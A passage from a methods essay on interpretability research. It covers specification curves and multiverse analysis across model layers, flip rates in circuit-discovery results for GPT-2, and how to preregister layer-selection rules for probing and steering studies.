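Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method in *Specification Curve* (2015; journal version 2020). They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. They then plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with a panel underneath marking the choices behind each one.

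One of their examples is a study claiming that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters, each proposing a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications. The effect was in the predicted direction in 1,704 of them, but it was statistically significant in only 37.

Those 1,704 results are weaker support than their number suggests, because the specifications all use the same storms and tend to agree even when there is no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all the specifications each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffles, which gives a p-value of .85. In another example, on whether job applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer replies, 85 of 90 specifications were significant, and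 fewer than 1 in 500 shuffles gave a result that extreme.

The same test works for layers. The permutation test described earlier records only the best layer's score after each shuffle. A researcher could instead record the median score or the number of specifications that score above a threshold. This would test the whole set of results, not just the maximum.

### The layer curve as the smallest multiverse

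Steegen et al. argue that a researcher who makes even one arbitrary choice should show how much the result depends on it. If that choice is the layer, the multiverse analysis is a plot of the score at every layer. Anyone who has run a sweep already has these scores, so publishing them takes almost no extra work.

A layer curve is most useful if it also shows the uncertainty at each layer, the layer the selection rule chose, and the best score the same sweep reaches with shuffled labels. For the imaginary team with the 0.94 probe, such a curve would have shown whether layer 20 stood out. The trend across layers is more stable than the position of the peak, which often moved a long way when Noël resampled the test prompts for evaluation awareness.

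The rule against duplicate specifications is hard to apply to layers. Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), which are so similar that running both adds nothing. Neighbouring layers are often nearly as similar, and a 64-layer model might contribute dozens of near-copies of one result. But results can change sharply from one layer to the next, as the logit lens readings for submarines did in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A sensible compromise is to plot every layer on the curve, but to combine other choices with only a smaller set of evenly spaced layers, chosen in advance.

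Researchers need those combinations because the best layer can depend on the other choices. Bhandari and colleagues found that it depended on the type of probe, which they could not have seen from a curve for only one type.

### An invented example with 20 specifications

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model represents that a question has a false premise. (The numbers here are invented.) The researcher tests five layers, two pooling rules (the last token, or an average over all tokens) and two probes (logistic regression, or the difference between the class averages). That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 specifications. The result of each specification counts as "present" if its AUROC is higher than 95% of the AUROCs from shuffled labels, and as "absent" otherwise.

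| Layer | Last token, logistic | Last token, difference | Average, logistic | Average, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| 8 | present | absent | absent | absent |
| 16 | present | present | present | present |
| 20 | present | present | present | absent |
| 24 | present | present | present | present |

Twelve specifications give "present" and eight give "absent". The *modal share*, meaning the share of specifications that give the most common conclusion, is 12/20, or 60%. The *flip rate* is the chance that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different conclusions. If N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to conclusion c, the flip rate is

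F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here that is 1 − (12 × 11 + 8 × 7) / (20 × 19), or 0.51. The maximum for 20 specifications and two possible conclusions is 0.53, so these results disagree almost as much as possible.

To find out which choice is responsible, the researcher can compare only specifications that share an option. Suppose the researcher decided beforehand to treat the first half of the network as early and the second half as late. The 12 late specifications (layers 16, 20 and 24) include 11 "present" and 1 "absent", and the 8 early ones include 1 "present" and 7 "absent". The flip rate within these groups is

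1 − (11 × 10 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 7 × 6) / (12 × 11 + 8 × 7) = 0.19

Grouping the specifications by pooling rule or by probe instead leaves the flip rate at 0.51. Depth therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, and the other two choices hardly matter. Generalizability theory, which Noël used for evaluation awareness, similarly divides the variance of numerical scores among its sources.

The researcher should report that the property is readable from layer 16 onwards but mostly not at layers 4 and 8. Reporting only that 60% of the analyses found it would leave out this difference between layers. The single "present" result at layer 8 may be a false positive, since each specification has a 5% chance of producing one.

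The researcher fixed the boundary between early and late beforehand. This matters because, although a random split would leave the flip rate at 0.51 on average, trying every split and keeping the best would produce an apparent pattern in almost any set of results.

Some studies in earlier sections come close to this design. For example, Natarajan and colleagues varied layer together with other choices in their work on deception probes, as did Jeong and colleagues in their steering sweep.

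### Where is the circuit?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used the flip rate to test *circuit discovery*, a family of methods that look for the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. These methods estimate how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributes to the behaviour, and keep the most important connections as the circuit.

Mahale's interest comes from regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. A provider might submit a circuit for this purpose, but it would be worth little if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would have submitted an incompatible one.

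The study used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 32,491 possible connections, and one well-studied task, indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale preregistered a grid of seven choices and took every option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective for scoring connections | 7 |
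| Method for disabling a connection | 7 |
| Type of altered prompt that supplies replacement activations | 4 (for five of the seven methods above) |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

The layer isn't among these choices because it is part of the conclusion. A fixed program summarized each circuit by whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

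The full grid has 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those (52%), no circuit met the threshold. Of the circuits found in the other 7,561, 47.9% were mainly in the early layers, 43.6% in the late layers and 8.5% in the middle. Two analysts could therefore easily give contradictory accounts of where the same model performs the same task.

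| What the statement includes | Flip rate | Flip rate at a fixed circuit size | Same, for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer band only | 57% | 27% | 38% |
| Layer band and size class | 73% | 27% | 42% |

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Judging by the published counts, every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections was labelled "early, distributed". Those 2,692 circuits account for about three-quarters of all the "early" results. Among the smaller circuits, about 68% were mainly in the late layers and 19% in the early ones. A circuit with 10,000 connections includes almost a third of the network's connections, so it hardly locates the behaviour. Its layer band may depend more on how the program assigns bands than on GPT-2.

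About nine in ten of the same-size pairs behind the 27% come from circuits with 10 or 10,000 connections. The circuits with 10,000 connections never disagree, because they all get the same statement. Among those with 10 connections, the full statement flips in 45% of pairs, compared with 73% for random circuits of that size. So the methods find something real about where the behaviour is, but two analysts who both want a small circuit would still disagree nearly half the time.

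Fixing any one of the seven choices still leaves a high flip rate for the full statement. When all analysts use the same evaluation metric, the rate falls from 73% to 59%. Fixing any of the other six choices leaves it at 70% or more, and fixing the random seed barely changes it.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. This disagreement would matter less if the circuits were versions of one mechanism, so Mahale also compared what they do. Two circuits typically agreed on whether the answer was right in 60% of test examples, but this was barely more than two circuits with those accuracies would reach by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the circuits were not interchangeable.

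Mahale proposes accepting a statement as evidence only if its modal share is high enough. The most lenient threshold in the study is 80%. The full statement reached 41%, and even the vaguest version tested, which has only two possible statements, reached 73%.

### How far the circuit result goes

The study covers one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but not yet run when the paper appeared.

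The discarded specifications are a more immediate problem because the threshold removed them unevenly. It removed 78% of the specifications that used the sufficiency metric and almost none of those that used comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving results, although the original grid gave equal shares to four metrics. The near-even split between early and late layers partly reflects this imbalance, and a different threshold rule could have produced a different split.

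Mahale also wrote the program that turns circuits into statements. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between size classes were changed, and was still 57% when size was removed altogether. The paper reports no similar check for the boundaries between early, middle and late layers, which matter more for a claim about location.

All the options come from a single software library, which lacks at least one defensible way of disabling connections. Additional specifications could agree with the majority and lower the flip rate, so Mahale's conclusion that the measured rate is a lower bound for the field's full set of choices doesn't follow.

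A summary of a whole multiverse can mislead, as one comparison in the study shows. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than random ones (73% versus 68%), which would suggest that the discovery methods do worse than random selection. At a fixed size, however, the discovered circuits had the lower flip rate. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component and all get the same statement, which makes them look very consistent. Mahale had preregistered the pooled comparison but did not treat its direction as a finding, and warns that the same reversal can happen in any multiverse where different choices select objects of different sizes.

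### Who decides what is defensible?

A researcher could still get a preferred result by choosing which options to include. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only an expert can draw up the list and that experts will disagree. They argue that a specification curve still helps because it separates disagreements about which analyses are valid from those that arise when teams agree on what is valid but report different analyses. Publishing all the results settles only the second kind.

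In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a case of the first kind. One team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. A second team rejected some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media and girls' well-being.

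Steegen et al. and Mahale took their options from published work, which makes it harder to invent convenient ones. But published options aren't necessarily good. For example, layer 15 has been a published choice for steering, but that is weak evidence that it suits a 42-layer model.

A list can also leave out choices that nobody thought of. Balaji and colleagues describe a project in which AI agents analysed one dataset in many ways, and about a third of the 1,120 decision items recovered from their work fell outside the categories the researchers had prepared. At least one of the missing choices changed a conclusion. Few people would list a detail like the line breaks in Noël's prompts, which once reversed the sign of a main result. Balaji and colleagues built a tool that extracts the choices from the analysts' code instead of starting from a fixed list.

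Limited compute forces further selection. A probe takes seconds to train, but a multiverse that includes sparse autoencoders might need a new autoencoder for every combination of layer, dictionary size and seed. In such cases, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a small set of the most important combinations. It also recommends preregistering that set, because choosing which combinations are important is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and reporting the combinations that fail to run, which would otherwise go unrecorded. Mahale's crashed objective and 8,279 missing circuits show how many combinations can fail.

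### Can poor layers hide a real effect?

Including too many options can do as much harm as leaving some out. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out that if a study involves five decisions with two options each, and one option in each pair is better, only 1 of the 32 combinations (3%) gets all five right, and the results from the other 31 can obscure its result.

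Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and significant results appeared in both directions. One reason is that many specifications controlled for fatigue, which in this simulation was a consequence of both inflammation and depression. Controlling for a shared consequence distorts the estimated relationship between its causes. They considered only 12 of the specifications justified. They analysed those in two separate sets of six, because a researcher who didn't know the true model couldn't know what role fatigue played.

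A layer multiverse can go wrong in the same way. If a concept is readable only at layers 20 to 24 of a 32-layer model, an average over all layers would make a strong local signal look weak. Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest sorting decisions into three types before running anything, and the types carry over fairly well to layers:

- If the options are practically equivalent, they belong in the same multiverse. Layers 12 and 13 in Bajwa and Poesio's deception sweep, which both had perfect training scores, are a plausible case.
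- If one option is known to be worse, it should stay out. The input vectors at h_0 contain no information from other tokens, so they are a poor place to look for the meaning of a whole sentence, although they are useful as a baseline.
- If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, researchers should explore them separately instead of pooling them. Most choices between layers probably belong here.

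The reason for excluding a layer must be independent of the result under study. Del Giudice and Gangestad allow researchers to drop a poor measure after seeing the data, provided they judge it by its relationship with other measures and not with the outcome. Similarly, a researcher could exclude layers where probes fail on a simpler, related property. Excluding layers for low scores on the property under study would amount to picking the best layer.

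Dilution is mainly a problem for averages and counts. A layer curve shows a peak at layers 20 to 24 no matter how many poor layers surround it, which is another reason to publish the curve as well as a summary.

### Why 12 out of 20 isn't a 60% chance

The modal share depends on which specifications the researcher chose, so 12 "present" results out of 20 don't make the property 60% likely to be there. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) explicitly avoid treating specifications as a random sample from a larger population of analyses, or giving their frequencies a direct probabilistic meaning.

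In the invented example, testing two more late layers, with "present" in all eight new specifications, would raise the share to 20 out of 28, or 71%. Testing two more early layers, with "absent" each time, would lower it to 12 out of 28, or 43%. The model is the same in both cases, so the share depends on which layers are tested. For this reason, Mahale computes no p-values across specifications and says that the intervals around the flip rates apply only to the grid used.

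Rohrer and colleagues discuss an alternative interpretation, in which any result from a justified specification counts as possible, however rare it is. This avoids the false probabilities, but it gives one odd specification as much weight as a hundred ordinary ones, so it works only if every specification is well justified. They also acknowledge that researchers rarely find this interpretation attractive, because journals prefer papers that confirm something.

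The permutation test for a whole specification curve gives a valid p-value because it reruns every specification on each shuffled dataset, which accounts for the overlap between specifications. But it tests only whether there is any effect, not which layers carry the information.

### What is a multiverse for?

Many of these disagreements come from different ideas about the purpose of the method. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses. Researchers can use a multiverse to criticise a study by showing that other reasonable analyses would have given different results. They can use it to persuade sceptics that a result is robust, as Rohrer did in arguing that birth order has little effect on most personality traits. Or they can use it for inference, to decide what is true when they don't know how best to analyse their data.

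Rohrer and colleagues are most doubtful about inference, partly because the specifications may not all address the same question. They cite a dispute in political science over one multiverse. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, report that it contained 3.6 billion specifications. Its developers concluded that results in the field vary enormously. A critic replied that many of the specifications were unjustified and that the results became more stable without them.

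The original proposals differed on whether to combine the results into one summary. Steegen et al. wrote that a multiverse doesn't produce a single number, although they suggested averaging the p-values as a first step for anyone who wanted one. Simonsohn and colleagues made a joint test part of their method. Linde, Sun and Chan describe an underlying conflict between people who find the spread of estimates meaningful by itself and people who think each estimate makes sense only alongside the choices that produced it. They favour the second view and criticise the usual plots for not supporting it, because a density plot leaves out the choices and a specification curve with 1,728 entries is practically unreadable. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 250 of their specifications. Linde, Sun and Chan instead draw a decision tree and prune it until only the most influential choices remain.

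For layers, there is a strong argument for the second view, because the layer may be part of the question. Whether a probe can read truthfulness at layer 5 is a different question from whether it can at layer 20, so the answers can differ without contradicting each other. The disagreement between depths in the invented example is therefore a finding about the model. In Mahale's study, by contrast, every specification was an attempt to locate the same behaviour in GPT-2, so "early" and "late" can't both be right as general answers.

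Whether the choice of layer is arbitrary therefore depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that one probing method beats another, results that vary across layers weaken the claim. If the claim is that truthfulness becomes readable halfway through the network, the researcher should vary everything else, such as the probe, the pooling rule and the training data, and check whether the layer curve keeps its shape.

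## Preregistering the layer or the rule that picks it

*Preregistration* settles the choices before anyone sees the results, whereas a multiverse analysis shows what happens under many choices. Researchers write down their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis, and store the plan somewhere that records the date, so that readers can compare it with the finished paper. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why.

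Gelman and Loken described a problem in which the data guide a researcher's choice of a single analysis. Preregistering the layer, or the rule for choosing it, removes the researcher's freedom to choose a layer this way, provided the researcher writes the plan before looking at the data.

### Proposals for AI research

Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for decades, and many psychologists adopted the practice after their field's replication crisis. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) made an early proposal to do the same in research on language technology. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. They listed questions about hypotheses, measures, parameter settings and data splits for researchers to answer in advance. They would require this only for *confirmatory* research, which tests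 a hypothesis, and not for *exploratory* research, which looks for hypotheses worth testing. They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) debated preregistration through two invented philosophers, one in favour and one sceptical, in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. They concluded that the field should require preregistration only for confirmatory work where a false positive could do serious harm, as in legal or medical applications.

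Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, split preregistration into two stages. Before training any model, researchers register the question, the data, the metric and the baselines. After training and validation, but before opening the test set, they register the finished model and any changes to the first plan. Hofman and colleagues tried this with six PhD students, who had to predict teenage depression from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option, and some would probably have tried both classification and regression and kept whichever looked better. Asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, half the students described steps that could have biased the result.

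*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* added a section on pilot work, where researchers state how many prompts and models they tried before writing the plan. To show why this matters, the paper reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed a stronger effect than people usually do, no effect, or the reverse effect.

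All of these forms are general, so researchers who study a model's internals have to add the details about layers.

### What to fix in advance

The plan needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame several misleading findings on vague hypotheses with no stated null outcome. "At the chosen layer, the probe will beat a classifier that sees only word counts" is much easier to disprove than "The middle layers represent truthfulness." Researchers should also state whether they claim that information is present, that it is present at a particular depth, or that the model uses it.

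Researchers next specify the candidate layers, their numbering, and any layers they exclude. Billa's lens method would have failed on geography prompts if it had included the final layer, so an exclusion like that belongs in the plan. The selection rule needs a score, a dataset and a tie-break. The researchers also have to set aside test data, choose a null comparison, and commit to publishing the results for the layers they don't choose.

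A registered threshold is only useful if it is hard to pass by chance, which the five-layer gap in the emotion-steering study was not.

The table gives two sample plans for a 32-layer model, using the false-premise example from the previous section.

| What to fix | Probe study | Steering study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At one or more layers, a linear probe can read whether a question has a false premise | Adding a vector makes the model point out false premises more often |
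| Candidates | Residual stream after layers 1 to 32, at the question's last token | Layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, each at three strengths (21 settings) |
| Selection rule | Highest AUROC on 500 selection questions; the earliest layer wins a tie | Largest increase on 200 selection prompts, among settings that pass a fixed fluency test; the weakest strength, then the earliest layer, wins a tie |
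| Test data | 1,000 questions on new topics, scored once | 500 prompts on new topics, run once |
| Null comparison | A classifier that sees only word counts, and 20 random-weight copies of the model that go through the same search | Five random vectors that go through the same search |
| Threshold | AUROC at least 0.05 above the word-count classifier, with a 95% interval for the difference above zero, and higher than all 20 random copies | An increase at least 10 percentage points larger than with any random vector, with 95% intervals for the differences above zero |
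| Check that the method works | At the chosen layer, a probe must identify questions about people with an AUROC of at least 0.90 | Telling the model to check premises must raise the share of corrections by at least 10 points |
| Other layers | Publish the test AUROC at all 32 layers, labelled exploratory | Publish the selection results for all 21 settings |

In the probe study, beating all 20 random copies corresponds to a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. In the steering study, the random vectors get their own search because a tuned method has an unfair advantage over an untuned control. The searches require 6 × 21 × 200 = 25,200 generated answers before the test begins, so a team with less compute might test fewer layers.

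If the check in the second-to-last row fails, the researchers report the study as uninformative. If the check passes but the result misses the threshold, they report that this procedure didn't find the effect.

### A rule or a layer number?

Registering a rule is often better than registering a layer number, because researchers rarely know in advance which layer will work in a new model. The best layer can differ widely even within one model family, as it did for the prompt-injection probes of Dong and colleagues. A rule such as "choose the layer with the highest AUROC on the selection set" adapts to each model.

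The two-stage preregistration proposed by Hofman and colleagues suits layer choice well. Researchers can register the rule for choosing a layer before training any probes, then register the chosen layer before opening the test set. The second registration shows that they didn't change the layer after seeing the test score.

The rule has to be complete enough for someone else to run it and get the same layer. Bajwa and Poesio's deception sweep, for instance, would not have identified a single layer without a tie-break. It also helps to say what happens if every layer scores close to chance, since the rule will still pick one.

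Preregistering a layer number makes more sense than preregistering a selection rule when a study replicates a result at the same layer of the same model, or tests a claim about one particular depth. It also saves data, because the researchers don't need to set any aside for choosing the layer.

### A registered hypothesis that failed

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a language model represents the consequences of an option it doesn't choose. Each prompt described a small network of paths with rewards at the ends, and Gemma 4 31B had to choose between two starting options, A and B. Sion then applied a probe to the activations just before the answer to try to identify the second state on the path the model had rejected. There were six candidate states, and the probe had to be right on both of two related problems, so guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 36 (2.8%).

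Sion preregistered a rule for choosing the layer instead of naming one. The plan listed 17 depths, two probe sizes, four regularisation strengths and three random seeds, which made 408 probes. For each combination of depth, probe size and regularisation strength, the rule averaged the scores on 77 pairs of development problems over the three seeds, then picked the combination with the highest average. Ties went to the smaller probe, then to stronger regularisation, then to the earlier depth.

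The rule picked depth 32, but no setting scored above 3.0%, or about 2.3 correct pairs out of 77. Guessing would give 2.1, so the choice was probably little more than noise. A simple classifier that used features of the text and the model's answer scored 15.6%. Without a plan, a researcher might well have tried more layers or another kind of probe and reported whichever worked. The plan didn't allow that, so Sion froze the probe and opened the locked test set once.

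The probe was right on about 6 of the 293 test pairs (2.0%), and the text classifier on about 57 (19.5%). The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, but the probe beat only one. Sion recorded the hypothesis as "not met" and ruled out using the test set to choose any further methods. The plan called for several follow-up tests at the chosen depth only if the probe succeeded, so Sion didn't run them.

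Exploratory work on the development data then found a likely reason for the failure. The probe compared the activations with fixed vectors for the candidates' labels, and with those vectors it couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. A version with better vectors got 68.8% of pairs right. But the task had only two states at the second level, one on each path, so a probe could find the rejected state by identifying the chosen one and taking the other. A control that did this got 81.8%.

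Registration therefore kept a failed test from looking like a success, but it couldn't fix a poor probe or a flawed task. A better layer rule wouldn't have helped much either.

### Labelling every analysis

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), Merin studies whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write down. The paper handles layers in several ways. An appendix labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, pilot or post hoc, and separates the post hoc analyses by whether Merin wrote down how to interpret the result before running them.

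In one preregistered test, Merin fixed the layers directly. The test measured whether a probe could read a digit copied from the question by comparing prompts that differed only in that digit. To count as a replication, the probe's accuracy had to average at least 0.80 over layers 7, 14, 21 and 28 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the criteria also limited how well ordinary probes could do. Averaging over fixed layers prevents picking the best one. The average was 0.88. A similar test on Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same layers up to four times, averaged 0.79, and Merin recorded that result as mixed.

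In another test, Merin used pilots to choose the layers. The prompts asked for the capital of the country where a given city is located, so the model had to work out the country without writing it. In the pilots, Merin replaced the whole activation at the city's last token with the one from a city in another country. This changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts at layers 4 to 12 and in none at layer 24. Merin then registered layers 8, 12 and 16 for a narrower test that replaced only the directions representing the country. This changed the answer in 79% of 1,038 pairs, while replacing random directions changed it in none. The pilots didn't include the narrower replacement, so they guided the choice of layers without revealing the registered result.

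Merin chose one layer on test data. For ordinary probes that see one prompt at a time, it reports the layer that did best on the test questions. This favours the ordinary probes, which were expected to do worse, so any inflation from this selection works against the paper's claim.

The labels also show where the evidence is weaker. A first study of intermediate values scored 0.118, below the registered threshold of 0.15. After seeing this result, Merin set a lower threshold for the second study, and the word problems passed it. That is less convincing than passing the original threshold, and the appendix records when Merin set the new one. The appendix also lists mistakes in carrying out the plans, such as a run whose code used a stricter accuracy requirement than the registered one.

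Mahale preregistered the analysis options and the program that summarised each circuit, but no layer, because the circuit's location was the result under study. Before running the analyses, Mahale also drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise.

A dated, append-only log records every departure from the plan and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the affected result. When the usual method for calculating uncertainty failed for one group of results, Mahale reported those results without intervals rather than design a new method after the fact. For the planned replication on Pythia-160M, Mahale has already registered the criteria for replication and refutation.

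None of this has to be slow. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026, and the paper is dated 12 August.

### Looking first and registering later

A time stamp doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already run the sweep. Running the sweep first is especially easy with layers, because one pass through the model gives the activations at every depth. Saving them for 4,800 problems took Sion about ten minutes on one GPU and cost $0.58, and training all the probes took about 35 minutes on ordinary processors. A researcher could do this in an afternoon, pick the best layer and then register it.

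Some economists argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions without telling anyone. Its section on pilot work is meant to disclose those attempts. Dishonest researchers could still hide them, but they would have to write something false rather than just leave something out.

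Open weights and public datasets make the problem harder, because anyone can download a model and a benchmark and run both before writing a plan. In most psychology experiments, the data don't exist until the participants arrive. The sceptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues points out that if researchers had to register before data collection, each dataset could support only one preregistered study, and few language papers introduce new data. The defender answers that more new test sets would be good anyway. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommend confirming positive results on a new test set.

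Researchers can rule out an early look at the test data by writing the test items after registering the plan, or by having someone else keep the answers. Testing on new items avoids the inflated results that come from choosing a layer and testing it on the same data, even if the researcher already knows which layer works best. It doesn't show whether the finding holds in other models.

A model released after registration provides a stronger test, since outsiders can't have tried any of its layers. Researchers almost have to register a rule rather than a specific layer in this case, because they may not know how many layers the model will have.

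The dates of the plans also need outside evidence. Merin saved each plan in a private code repository before the run or analysis and uploaded nearly all of them to GitHub beforehand, so the dates of the uploaded plans don't depend only on Merin's own computer. For five studies, however, Merin couldn't recover the time of the first run.

### Room for exploration

Most interpretability research is exploratory, and a researcher who had to name every hypothesis in advance would miss a lot. Gelman and Loken themselves wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. The sceptic in the dialogue also worries that if preregistration becomes prestigious, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses.

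The usual reply is that exploratory work doesn't need to be registered, only labeled as exploratory, and that researchers can register a second stage for the findings they care about most. Merin's study shows how this can work. One of its tests, meant to detect computed values, failed on a case where the model had certainly computed the value. Merin explored the saved activations to find out why, designed a replacement test, and froze it before trying it on new problems and a second model. The replacement passed on both.

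A confirmatory stage isn't always worth running. In a follow-up to the failed hypothesis, Sion decided against a new locked test because, even with 600 new groups of problems, it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the exploratory data.

Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only where errors would have serious consequences, which seems reasonable for layer choice too. A company that relies on a deception probe to monitor its models should want a registered test of that probe, but a first look at which layers respond to a concept doesn't need one.

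### When the plan picks a bad layer

A preregistered study can fail because it used the wrong layer. Søgaard and colleagues note that one working setting is enough to show that a method can help, while showing that it doesn't help requires ruling out every setting. The same is true of layers, whether or not the study was preregistered.

Sion ran into this in the follow-up, which used a redesigned task. The rejected path now split in two, and the probe had to tell which branch led to a reward. The selection rule was based on the score for this target, which was close to chance, and led to layer 56. The plan also included an easier check, in which the probe had to identify the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates. It was right 39.9% of the time at layer 56 and 75.2% at layer 40. Because the layer 56 score was below the registered 80%, Sion classed the result as inconclusive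 rather than as evidence that the information was missing.

For the next round, Sion changed the rule to pick the layer that scored best on the easier check on a new set of problems, which was layer 40. On another set of unseen problems, the probe passed the same check with a score of 88.6%. It identified the rewarded branch of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. For the rejected path, it scored 52.1%, where guessing would give 50% (p = 0.18).

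This null result is more informative than the earlier one because the probe clearly works at this layer. The rejected path may still be readable at another layer, since the best layer for one target needn't be the best for another. Researchers who want a stronger negative result can register several layers and a rule for combining them. For example, they could test eight evenly spaced layers and conclude that the probe found nothing only if the upper limit of the interval at every layer falls below the smallest effect they care about.
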